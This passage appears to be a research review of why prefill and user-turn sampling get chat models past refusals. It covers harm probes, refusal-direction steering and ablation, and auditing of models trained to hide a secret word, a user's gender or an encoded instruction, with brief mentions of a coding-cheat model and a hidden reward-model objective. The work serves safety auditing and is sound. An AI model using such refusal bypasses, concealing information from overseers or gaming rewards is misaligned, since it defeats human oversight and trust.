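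Kwon tested whether the model complied with those requests because it had not recognized them as harmful. The test used a probe trained to tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the requests the model complied with scored 0.975 on average, those it refused when asked plainly scored 0.966, and harmless ones scored 0.055.

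Kwon points out that the prefill could not have changed a score taken at the end of the prompt, because a model's computation at one token can't depend on later tokens. The scores do rule out the possibility that the model complied because it took the requests to be harmless. Recognition of harm also has some effect on refusal when the prefill is weak. With a vaguer prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and complied with 29. A refused request had a higher harm score than a complied-with one in 63% to 72% of possible pairs, depending on the layer where Kwon read the score, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

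Next, Kwon tried to bring refusal back while leaving the prefill in place. The model processes every token through 28 layers, and Kwon added one of two signals to the activations at one layer while the model was replying. The first signal was the direction along which the probe reads harm. The second was what Kwon calls the model's refuse-state, which is the average difference between its activations early in a refusal and those at the same stage of a reply that complies.

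| Signal added | Part of the reply | Requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | about 3% |
| Harm direction | First token only | 9% |
| Harm direction | First half | 42% |
| Harm direction | Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Harm direction | Whole | 41% |
| Refuse-state | First token only | 13% |
| Refuse-state | First half | 74% |
| Refuse-state | Whole | 78% |
| Random vector of the same size as the refuse-state | First half | 0% |

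The "reply" in this table is only 22 tokens long, the prefill plus 18 more, so its first half is the prefill and about seven tokens. In another run, the first third did as well as the whole reply. Adding the harm direction only to the words the model generated, and not to the prefill, restored refusal in at most 3% of cases, so the harm signal had to reach the words the experimenter had supplied.

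Random directions are a necessary comparison because almost any disturbance can divert a model from the text it is writing. In a separate run, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of equal size restored 14% on average and one restored 60%. Kwon also replaced the activations at the start of the reply with those from harmful requests, which restored refusal in every case. But activations from harmless requests did the same, so Kwon attributed the result to disruption and discarded it.

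The refuse-state passed its random control easily. Kwon computed it from 260 requests and tested it on 100 others. On Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, it restored refusal in 69% of cases. On harmless requests it raised refusals only from 12% to 18%. It is less clear what the refuse-state represents. It comes from a model that is already several words into a refusal, so it may reflect the tendency to continue after "I cannot" more than any decision that produced those words. If refusal is decided in the first words of a reply, the two may be nearly the same.

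### Ordinary continuation or a defeated safeguard

A prefill could work in at least two ways. It might suppress a safety mechanism that would otherwise have stopped the model, or the model might simply continue it like any other text. To distinguish between these, Kwon needed to see what happens when a model stops drawing on the prefill, first in one that has a safety mechanism and then in one that doesn't.

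Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. At each step, it distributes a fixed total weight over the earlier positions. Kwon cut the attention links from the first nine generated tokens back to the prefill. As a control, Kwon cut links to other prompt tokens that had received the same total weight.

In the chat model, cutting the links to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% under the control. The share of replies containing harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%, compared with 50% under the control. Cutting the same links later in the reply had no effect.

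Kwon then repeated the procedure on the base version of the model. Harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% under the control. A seven-billion-parameter base model gave nearly the same result, falling from 68% to 30%, with the control at 66%. These models have no refusal mechanism to switch back on, so they can only have stopped because they had lost the text they were continuing. Since the chat model depends on the prefill in much the same way, Kwon concludes that the prefill mainly works by ordinary continuation. Without it, the chat model can fall back on refusing, while the base model writes something else.

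Refusal training does have some effect in this experiment. When the cut lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, the chat model moved 24% of the lost probability to words that begin a refusal, and the base model moved 3%. Kwon can't say whether this is a suppressed mechanism recovering or a learned habit of refusing by default.

Two more of Kwon's results support the continuation account. An equally agreeable opening that promised a poem led to no harmful instructions and almost no refusals, so agreeableness alone does not explain the harmful replies. Adding the harm direction restored refusal in 86% of cases after a one-word prefill, but in only 6% to 12% after a long opening that promised detailed instructions. If the opening words simply switched refusal off, it is hard to see why a longer opening would make refusal so much harder to restore.

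The base-model control is imperfect because Kwon gave the base models plain text and the chat model a chat template, so the conditions differ in format as well as training. This mostly helps the continuation account, since the dependence on the prefill appeared even without a template or an assistant role. But 76% of the chat model's replies still contained no refusal after the attention cut, and the cut could not affect the first generated word, which the model predicts from the last token of the prefill. Direct attention to the prefill is therefore only one of the ways in which the opening influences the reply.

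### Larger models and the counting of refusals

| Model | Refused when asked plainly | Refused after the prefill | Probe's separation of harmful from harmless requests (1 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.996 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 1.000 |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% | 1.00 |
| Phi-3-medium, 14B | 100% | 15% | 1.00 |

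The prefill worked on every model Kwon tried, but less well on the two largest. Six models from three families are too few to tell whether size or more thorough safety training made the difference. The full set of internal experiments covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. All six models are far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

Kwon counted refusals by searching replies for fixed phrases, such as those that usually open a refusal. A reply without such a phrase could be harmful, evasive or nonsense, so Kwon read a sample of 50 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Of the 48 without a refusal phrase, 45 had substantial harmful content, so the phrase count is roughly right for that model.

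Counting refusal phrases is a poorer guide for the larger 7B model. After a prefill, 76% of its replies had no refusal phrase, but an automated check, which Kwon considers conservative, found harmful instructions in only 16%. Cutting attention to the prefill removed those instructions completely, while the control left them at 23%. The number of refusal phrases did not go up, so a researcher who counted only phrases would have missed the effect.

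### What happens before the first word

Some of the processing that leads to a refusal seems to happen before the reply's first word, at the template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. This complicates the view that refusal is decided in the first words.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed the template tokens that follow the request and had three chat models reply directly from the end of the request. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3. At the last token of the request, the models' activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

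To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions represent different things, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether each of a set of harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answer to "Yes", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No", the correct answer for a harmless request. The models could therefore move towards refusing a request without classifying it as harmful.

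The opening tokens of the assistant's turn are also informative when inserted later in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted them partway through replies and trained probes on the activations there. The probes separated harmful from harmless replies much more clearly at the inserted tokens than at the words of the reply, and the separation became clearer the further the reply had gone. A model that is well into a harmful answer evidently still carries information about the harm, and inserting the opening tokens again makes that information easier to detect.

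These results make the first-words view and the persona view harder to distinguish. If a model prepares its refusal at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then the reply and the assistant's role start at the same place. With a prefill, the model starts generating after that marker, while sampling the user's turn replaces it with a different one. Either method could avoid a refusal that depends on the assistant's marker, so success with one is little evidence for which view is right.

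### Directions and layers

Researchers have also looked for refusal in the network itself, and what they found limits how literally one can take the idea of a single early decision. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, a set of harmful and a set of harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the template tokens just before the reply and subtracted one average from the other:

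r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They computed this vector at every layer and at each of those tokens, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Removing the component along r from the model's activations largely stopped it from refusing. Adding r made it refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga, which a Gemma model then described as potentially harmful. Researchers still use this direction. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures how closely a model's activations align with it on multiple-choice and open-ended prompts.

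A model can have more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for additional directions by optimization instead of averaging. They found cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They also found independent directions, where interfering with one leaves the other's effect intact.

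Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, partly reconcile the two results. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, requests with missing information and requests for things the model can't do. Many of these directions were far apart, some nearly at right angles. But adding any of them had almost the same effect. The models refused more of everything, including harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Removing directions was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models hardly refused dangerous requests but still refused 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

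That last result matters for auditing because none of the 11 categories covers information that a developer has trained a model to withhold. The Taboo model's refusal to name its word might use the safety direction or something else, so findings about harmful requests may not apply to it.

Kwon also found no single switch for refusal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best single direction separated refusals from compliance with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, while a probe using all directions reached about 0.85. In SmolLM2, however, one direction did as well as the full probe. Disabling any one of Qwen's 336 attention heads had no effect on refusal.

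Early evidence about layers comes from Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*. They took the prediction for the first word of Llama 2 13B's reply from an earlier layer, skipping the rest of the model's 40 layers. From the second word on, the model ran normally. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the model responded to 39% with no intervention. The best single layer raised this only to 40%, but 55% of the requests got a response from at least one of the later layers they tried. Each request had a dozen or so chances to count towards that 55%, which must account for part of the increase. Still, the intervention changed only how the model chose its first word, and for some requests that was enough to get a response.

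In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari make the most direct attempt to find the responsible layers. In two pairs of models, they copied parts of a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training. Besides attention, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token separately. The larger test on one pair used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the counterpart refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse only 8. The MLP weights also caused 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights.

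Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that helped most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, three for each pair, but the claim about the middle layers is much less well supported than the advantage of MLP weights over attention weights. In the larger test, those four layers alone produced 13 refusals out of 100, and the next best block produced 11. In the second pair, they produced two, one and no refusals on three sets of 30 prompts. Where no block produced any, a tie-break based on other safe answers decided the order. In the first pair, copying the entire second half of the network produced 44 refusals, while copying the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, produced only 24.

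Each layer processes every token, while the first-words view is about position in the text, so evidence about layers can't substitute for evidence about position, or the reverse. The same MLP weights process both the user's turn and the assistant's. If refusal is stored in those weights, it is available in both turns, and something in the preceding text must determine whether it takes effect.

### What follows for the user's turn

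Neither Kwon nor Qi and colleagues tested a user-turn condition, so the predictions here are inferences from their results. The simplest prediction is that the speaker should hardly matter once the opening words are the same. If starting the assistant's turn with "My secret is" gets the model to reveal the word, starting the user's turn that way should work about as well. A large gap between the two would count against the first-words view.

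Sampling the user's turn should help much less when no words are supplied. The model has little reason to begin a user's message with a refusal, but nothing prompts it to mention the secret either. The reward-model experiment fits this, since simulated users revealed much less than the narrations did, though the narrations differed from the simulated user turns in more than their endings.

Longer, more specific openings should reveal more than short ones in either turn, since the long prefill in Kwon's experiment was much harder to reverse. But continuation can also work against the auditor, because user-turn sampling normally starts just after the assistant has refused, and the model continues from that refusal too. The users in the Taboo training data always guess wrong, so a sampled user may also guess wrong unless the supplied words make a correct guess more natural.

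If this view is right, supplying the opening of a reply should also help less against lies than against refusals. A refusal has a recognizable beginning, and a prefill can skip it. A false statement about the Tiananmen protests can start with the same words as a true one and may only become false at a date or a number halfway through the sentence. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell how much of the sentence to supply.

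## The view that post-training changes the user's voice too

A chat model uses the same weights to write the assistant's turn and the user's turn, so enough training on the assistant could also change how it writes the user. An auditor who samples the user's turn would then get text that partly resembles the assistant's. On both of the earlier views, refusal training leaves the user's turn mostly unchanged.

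Loss masking does not prevent this. After one small training step of size η, the log-probability of a piece of user text u changes by approximately

Δ log p(u) ≈ η Σₜ mₜ (g_u · gₜ)

Here gₜ is the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the probability of the training token xₜ, g_u is the corresponding direction for the user text, and mₜ is the mask that limits the sum to assistant tokens. The probability of the user text stays the same only if the products happen to add up to zero. A phrase like "I'd rather not say" presumably depends on many of the same weights in either turn, so training the model to write it in the assistant turn should make the model a little more likely to write it in the user turn too. No error signal pulls the user text back towards the way people write.

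The formula gives no idea of how large the effect is. That takes experiments, and the ones so far measure rather different things.

### Privilege and dominance

People who study whether AI systems could have minds use the term *persona privilege* when a model treats the assistant differently from the other characters it can play. For example, the assistant's traits might persist better over a long conversation, or the model might have internal machinery that serves only the assistant. A model could have this kind of privilege without any change to how it plays the user. *Dominance* is a stronger kind, in which the assistant's traits spread through the model or crowd out its ability to play anyone else.

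Some forms of dominance would matter much more to an auditor than others. If only the assistant's style spreads, the sampled user turns may contain bullet points but can still reveal the secret. If the model can no longer write as a user at all, the samples are useless, but the auditor can see that they are. The spread of the assistant's preferences is more dangerous, because the user turns might then sound natural but omit the same things the assistant withholds, and the auditor would take the omission as evidence that there was nothing to find.

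### What models write in the user's turn

Informal tests of two open models in 2026 gave very different results. Qwen3-32B continued half-written user messages fluently. When a message was in broken English, the continuation was too, though perhaps slightly tidier. The model produced unsafe text more readily in the user's turn than in the assistant's, sometimes adding a disclaimer in the user's voice. It normally reasons between special markers before it answers, using phrases such as "Okay, so I need to" and "hmm". The same phrases also appeared in its user messages, outside the markers.

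Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, could hardly write a user's message. It either repeated a single word endlessly or wrote like the assistant, so that the user mentioned a problem and then offered to help with it. Heavier post-training at Google might explain the difference, but that is a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways. These are examples, and nobody counted how often each behavior occurred.

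Shekkizhar and colleagues counted how often 11 open models wrote a genuine follow-up on five sets of test questions. They defined this as a user turn that refers to, reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation. Most models' rates were close to zero when the software always chose the most probable token. Random sampling raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate to 22% on school mathematics and 35.9% on difficult science questions. The largest Qwen3.5 model reached 43.7% on a test of following instructions, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reached 47% on the science questions. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates. For example, a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 27.7% on the instruction test, more than twice the rate of one with 35 billion.

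Each family of models fails in its own way, so the failures are more informative than the successes. The table gives the judge model's labels for all five sets of questions.

| Content of the generated user turn | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original question again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's answer, copied or reworded | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning of the kind a model does before answering | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
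| Nothing, or a few characters | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| Anything else | 2.2% | 1.8% | 11.7% |

The gpt-oss and GLM columns look like dominance. Under the user's marker, gpt-oss often checked whether its own answer met the formatting rules, and GLM began with phrases like "Here's a thinking process". The Qwen column doesn't look like dominance, because Qwen repeated the question, as a user would at the start of a conversation. A model trained mainly on single exchanges would have learned to follow a user's marker with a fresh question. Shekkizhar and colleagues consider this explanation and can't rule it out, because none of the developers has released its post-training data.

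The labels are rough, since human reviewers agreed with the judge on the specific label in only 58.5% of cases, though they agreed on whether a turn was a genuine follow-up in 90.5%. The lack of base models is a bigger gap, because without them the study can't show that post-training took away an ability the models once had.

The near-zero rates also depend on the conversations. Someone who has just received a correct answer to an exam question has little left to say. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM's rate on school mathematics rose from 1% to 55%, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0% to 24.2%. Typical follow-ups asked the assistant to finish. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at zero. With real conversations about health, even the small Qwen3.5-2B produced genuine follow-ups 36.7% of the time. So an auditor will probably get more usable samples from a conversation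 that leaves the user something to react to, at least with some models.

### Assistants as imitation users

The missing comparison with base models exists in the work of Naous and colleagues on simulated users. They measured how well various models predict real people's messages to ChatGPT, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 26 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The base version of Llama 3 8B scored 98.3 and the assistant version 26.2. For a smaller Llama model, the scores were 37.7 and 26.1. If assistant training simply made models worse at predicting users, perplexity should have risen. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity with chats, since a base model is less likely to predict that the next message will ask for help with an essay.

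But assistant training also had effects that were hard to remove. Naous and colleagues trained the assistant and base versions of the 8B model on users' messages, then tested both on a second collection of conversations. The model that started as an assistant had a perplexity of 27.25, compared with 14.9 for the one that started from the base version (lower is better). The latter's perplexity was 7.4 when it also received a summary of what the user wanted. The larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one, which reached 18.45.

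Prompting an assistant to play a user gave the least convincing results. A detector of AI-written text rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human and the prompted assistants' messages 0% to 3%. In another test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer, and the simulator writes the user's reply. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer shouldn't be able to supply one, but the prompted assistants did in roughly 20% to 60% of cases.

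This is a fault in a user simulator, but it could help an auditor. One worry about the persona view was that a realistic user would not know what the assistant is hiding. Here the models revealed the assistant's knowledge while playing a user who should have lacked it. However, the answers were not secret, and the models wrote them in the assistant's turn under instructions to play a user, so the result only suggests what might happen in a real user turn.

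Behavior that carries over between the user and assistant turns can also make the auditor's job harder. When Qwen3-32B completed a prefilled user message about a censored subject and then answered it, the model went back to writing like the assistant and censoring the subject.

### The coin flip

The main evidence that preferences spread to the user's voice, and not just style, is an experiment by Marks, Lindsey and Olah. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished human turn in which a person asks for one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. Heads means a probability problem about dice, one of the model's favorite kinds of task, and tails means a harmful task that is among its least favorite. The person announces the toss, and the text breaks off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

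A preference for the word "heads" can't explain this. Marks, Lindsey and Olah combined five preferred tasks with five disliked ones and assigned heads and tails both ways, which made 50 versions. For each they computed the probability of the preferred result as a share of the two:

P(preferred) / [P(preferred) + P(disliked)]

In the example above, this is 0.88 / 0.89, or about 99%. Across the versions, Sonnet 4.5 gave the preferred result a much higher probability than the disliked one, while its base model typically gave each about 50%. Post-training therefore introduced the bias, even though the text is in the human's turn and reports a chance event that neither speaker controls.

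Marks, Lindsey and Olah offer three readings and do not choose between them:

- The preferences might belong to the language model itself, which has taken on the same likes and dislikes as the character it plays.
- The model might have learned to predict stories that go the way the assistant would want, so that the coin obliges the assistant much as luck favors the hero of a novel.
- The assistant's traits might have become more probable in everything the model writes, or in every character it plays. They call this persona leakage.

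The readings have different consequences for an audit. With persona leakage, a sampled user should share some of the assistant's reluctance, but perhaps not all of it, so drawing more samples would help. If the model favors stories that suit the assistant, the sampled users might be frank but never guess the secret. If the preferences belong to the model as a whole, choosing a different character won't avoid the problem, because the preference for keeping the secret influences every character the model writes. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. It also involved a preference that Anthropic had trained thoroughly into a commercial model, so the effect could be far weaker for the Taboo word, which the model was trained to keep secret using a few hundred conversations.

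A second observation by Marks, Lindsey and Olah is harder to explain on the other two views. When Sonnet 4.5 received the beginning of certain extremely harmful material as plain text, with no chat format, it always changed the subject. The text had no assistant turn, so the assistant's marker can't have triggered a refusal. The text also already contained the opening words, so the first-words view predicts that the model would continue it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah find that post-trained models in general are very resistant to writing such material in any format. They give no base-model result for this test, so some of the resistance may come from pretraining.

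This resistance seems to be the exception, because post-trained models otherwise mostly continue plain text as a base model would. Perhaps only very heavy training changes what a model writes outside the assistant's turn. If so, plain text and user turns would reveal the least about the subjects that developers guard most closely, and more about information that a model was trained only briefly to withhold.

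### Reading the user's words as the assistant

Post-training also changes what happens inside a model while it reads the user. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared a commercial model with its base model, using a white-box tool that they call the Jacobian lens. The lens translates the model's activations at any point in a text into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, either immediately or later on. For an activation h at a given layer, it computes

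lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J h) )

J is a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and all later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over a thousand prompts so that J reflects the model's general tendencies rather than its response to one text. W is the model's table for turning final activations into scores for each word.

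One example compares two versions of a message in which a user reports taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". The dose is normal in one version and eight times higher in the other. The researchers applied the lens at the word "is", before the user had asked anything. In the post-trained model, the top words included "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. In the base model, they were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both. The post-trained model had in effect begun the assistant's safety assessment in the middle of the user's sentence.

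The researchers also wrote nine prompts in which the user mentions a recent death while asking about something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked at or near the top while the post-trained model was still processing the message, and ranked lower in the base model. Both models expressed sympathy in their replies. Nine prompts is a small set, but the same pattern appeared in other kinds of prompt.

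Gurnee and colleagues suggest a reason based on how chat models are trained. A base model needs its activations at the user's words to predict the user's next word. A post-trained model no longer has to make that prediction, so it can use the same activations to prepare the assistant's reply. If so, a model might write poor user turns because it has reassigned the capacity it once used to write good ones.

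This is still evidence about how the model reads. When an auditor samples the user's turn, the model has to write it, and an assessment in its activations need not affect what it writes. Another of the paper's experiments shows this gap. The researchers found out which of two debatable options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its answer with the other one. The word "BUT" immediately became prominent in the lens, much more than in the base model. Yet the model argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases and never went back to argue for its own. When the prefill was a factual error or plainly contradicted what a described person would want, the model argued for it only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

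The opening words can determine what follows even when the assistant's objection is present, as the first-words view would predict. The factual errors show that they don't always do so. This experiment didn't include secrets, so it doesn't show whether a sampled user's objection to revealing one would behave like the model's opinion on food prices or like its knowledge of capital cities.

Other results from the lens suggest that some trained traits are closely tied to the assistant. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared on ordinary coding requests. They were more prominent when the researchers began the reply with "I" than at the marker just before it or over the first 20 words of the model's own replies. The researchers think the disposition may be bound to the model's identity. In the model with the hidden reward-model objective,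 they also found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even when the question was simple arithmetic. Repeating that measurement at the start of a user's turn would show whether the simulated user has the objective too.

### How firmly the assistant is fixed

If the assistant were fully dominant, it should be hard to move a model away from it. *The Assistant Axis* provides the best measurements of this. Lu and colleagues had three open models, including Qwen3-32B, answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each character and compared them with those of the model answering as itself:

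axis = mean activation as the default assistant − mean activation across the played characters

The direction that best separates the characters is nearly the same as this one. On a scale along it where the two most extreme characters are at 0 and 1, the default assistant is 0.03 from one end. Along the next nine directions, it is somewhere in the middle.

The models did tend towards the assistant character. When Qwen3-32B was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, its reply was that it was a language model developed in China. When the researchers shifted its activations slightly along the axis, away from the assistant, the reply gave São Paulo as its birthplace. The model could evidently still produce human characters after this small change.

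Ordinary conversation can also shift a model along the axis. In simulated chats about coding and writing, the three models stayed close to the assistant's end, but they drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. A model's position therefore seems to depend much more on the latest message than on its previous position.

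This counts against a strong form of dominance, at least in these three models, but all the measurements come from the assistant's side of the conversation, so they don't show where a sampled user falls on the axis. Anyone with the weights could find out by recording activations while the model writes the user's message. If the user falls near the assistant's end, that would suggest it is the assistant under another label. A position farther away would be more encouraging, though it wouldn't guarantee candor. In the same study, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was much more willing to help with harmful requests.

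## Whether the role or the supplied opening words do the work

When an auditor starts a user's message with "Yes, it's:" and lets the model finish it, they change both the speaker and the opening words. If the secret comes out, the cause could be the change of speaker (the persona view) or the supplied opening (the first-words view). To tell which, a researcher has to change one and hold the other fixed.

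*AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviors, provides separate tools for supplying opening words and changing the role. One tool lets the auditing agent supply the start of an assistant reply. Two others have the model write a user message, either to open a conversation or to follow up on one, with no words supplied. The table shows which combinations this and other studies of withheld content cover.

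| Where the model writes | No opening words | Opening words supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant's turn | The ordinary question, which serves as the usual baseline | Cywiński and colleagues; Casademunt and colleagues; Qi and colleagues; Kwon; *AuditBench* |
| User's turn | Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (1.2% of transcripts revealing); *AuditBench* | Cywiński and colleagues; Casademunt and colleagues |
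| Plain text, no template | Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (empty prompt); Casademunt and colleagues (a speaker label, but no words of the answer) | Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (narrations that break off before the reason) |

None of these studies sampled the user's turn of one model both with and without an opening. Let P(u, w) be the chance that the user's turn reveals the secret when the auditor supplies words, and P(u, 0) the chance when the auditor supplies none. P(a, w) and P(a, 0) are the same for the assistant's turn. Then

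effect of the speaker alone = P(u, 0) − P(a, 0)

effect of the opening in the user's turn = P(u, w) − P(u, 0)

Both formulas need P(u, 0), and the studies with the highest success rates didn't measure it.

### Three models with secrets

Besides the Taboo model, Cywiński and colleagues trained two others. The gender model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, learned from 500 questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender. On daily iron intake, for example, the female version recommends 18 mg for most women under 50, and the male version recommends 8 mg. In another 150 samples, users ask the model for their gender and it declines to answer. The trained model tended to confuse "my gender" with "your gender", so the researchers added 75 samples in which it explains that an AI has no gender.

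The third model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding of text as letters and digits. It is trained on about 43,000 samples to follow the hidden instruction, for instance by answering in the style of a telegram, and on 5,000 not to decode the instruction for anyone. Unlike the other two secrets, this one is in the prompt, so the model only has to read it, and Llama could already decode some Base64 before this training.

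The researchers used small models as auditors to imitate people who have to oversee a system more capable than their tools. Gemma 3 4B guessed the word and the gender. Llama 3.1 8B guessed the instruction, because it can't decode Base64 itself. The researchers told each auditor what kind of secret to expect and showed it a direct question, the secretive model's answer and one more sample from the method under test. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. A GPT-4 model rated how close in meaning each guess at the instruction was, and only the best guess counted, so the figures for the instruction are similarity scores out of 100, not success rates.

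| What the auditor received | Hidden word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A direct question and its answer | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| The same, plus a sample taken after many example chats in which an assistant gives up secrets | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| The same, plus an assistant prefill | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| The same, plus a user prefill | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

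With the assistant prefill, the model was still speaking as the assistant, yet it revealed the user's gender nearly every time. This is a problem for a simple version of the persona view. A defender could reply that the opening words are evidence about the character, since an assistant that begins by stating the user's gender is evidently not one that withholds it. That reply may be right, but it attributes most of the effect to the opening words.

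Moving the opening to the user's turn added about two points to the gender score and one to the instruction score. Both scores were already near the maximum, so these small gains don't show that the speaker is irrelevant. The table also doesn't measure how often the gender model states the user's gender in user messages sampled without a supplied opening.

The tuning also favored the user prefill. For gender, the researchers picked the assistant's opening from ten candidates and the user prefill from a hundred pairings of an assistant message and a user opening. The best of a hundred will usually beat the best of ten even if the speaker makes no difference, so those two points aren't evidence for the persona view.

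The encoded instruction comes closest to a controlled comparison. All five user openings the researchers tried also appear, word for word, among their ten assistant openings. In the final test the wordings differed slightly, but both had scored 100% in the assistant's turn during validation. Changing the speaker while keeping nearly the same words changed the score by less than one point, as the first-words view predicts. But this is also the weakest of the three secrets, because after "decodes to:", the decoded text is the natural continuation for any speaker. Llama might have supplied it without ever having learned to obey or conceal such instructions.

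### Why the word stayed hidden

Both kinds of prefill failed on the Taboo model, but not because it refused. Cywiński and colleagues sampled 1,000 completions of an assistant reply that opened with only a promise to give the word. This opening made refusals rare, but the completions also seldom included the correct word, "gold", and often gave a wrong one, such as "secret".

The researchers noticed that the model occasionally gave the word in another language, so they asked for it in 20 languages. The model refused as usual when given this request alone, but adding the same assistant prefill greatly raised the success rate. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning suppressed the English token for the secret word but not its translations.

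The training loss could teach the model to avoid "gold" even though the word never appears in the training conversations. At each position, the loss pushes down the score of every wrong token with a strength equal to the probability the model gave it. Suppose the model is writing a hint about wedding rings and gives "gold" a probability of 0.6, but the training text uses a different word. "Gold" then gets a downward push of 0.6, while the Spanish word "oro" gets almost none because it had almost no probability in an English sentence. Over hundreds of hints, the model would learn to avoid the word "gold" but keep the idea behind it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

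If the Taboo model's secrecy is tied to a token, neither a new speaker nor a new opening should help much. The 7.2% result for the user's turn fits that explanation. On the persona view, the user should have named the word freely, since only the assistant had a reason to hide it. However, training may also have made the user less likely to name the word. The researchers trained with Hugging Face's library, and if they kept its default setting for lists of messages, they taught the model to guess wrong when writing the user's turn, as every user in the training conversations does. The opening they chose, "Could it be:", put the model at the point where those wrong guesses had appeared in training.

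The language result also warrants some caution. The appendix describes combining a prefill with random noise in the activations as highly effective for the Taboo model, but this combination scores 4.7% on the benchmark, against 4.3% without noise. The description may come from an earlier draft, written before the researchers mixed unrelated chats into the training data, and the language experiment may date from the same time.

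An auditor would have done much better without insisting on a confession. When the researchers had the model give a single hint instead, the small auditor guessed the word 42% of the time.

### The effect of small changes in wording

For the gender model, Cywiński and colleagues tried ten assistant openings that announce the user's gender in slightly different ways. Success on the validation questions ranged from 44.6% to 88.0% and averaged 59%. The best opening ended with "The gender I've concluded for you is:" and the worst with "My analysis shows your gender is:". All ten figures are whole multiples of 1/92, so each probably comes from 92 trials. With that many trials, guessing would score between 40% and 60% about nineteen times in twenty. Six of the ten openings scored in that range, so they may have revealed nothing.

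Changing the wording within the assistant's turn moved the result by 43 points, while changing the speaker moved it by two. A researcher who compared only one opening per speaker could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of role.

The user's turn was just as sensitive, both to the opening and to the assistant message before it. In the most effective pair for gender, the assistant said that its programming kept it from guessing but that the user surely knew, and the user's turn began "For your information, I am:". Wording hardly mattered for the encoded instruction, where all ten assistant openings scored 98% or more. Harmful requests seem to fall between these extremes. Kwon tried six agreeable openings on a small model that refused every request when asked plainly. With these openings, it refused between 0% and 37% of the requests, depending on the opening.

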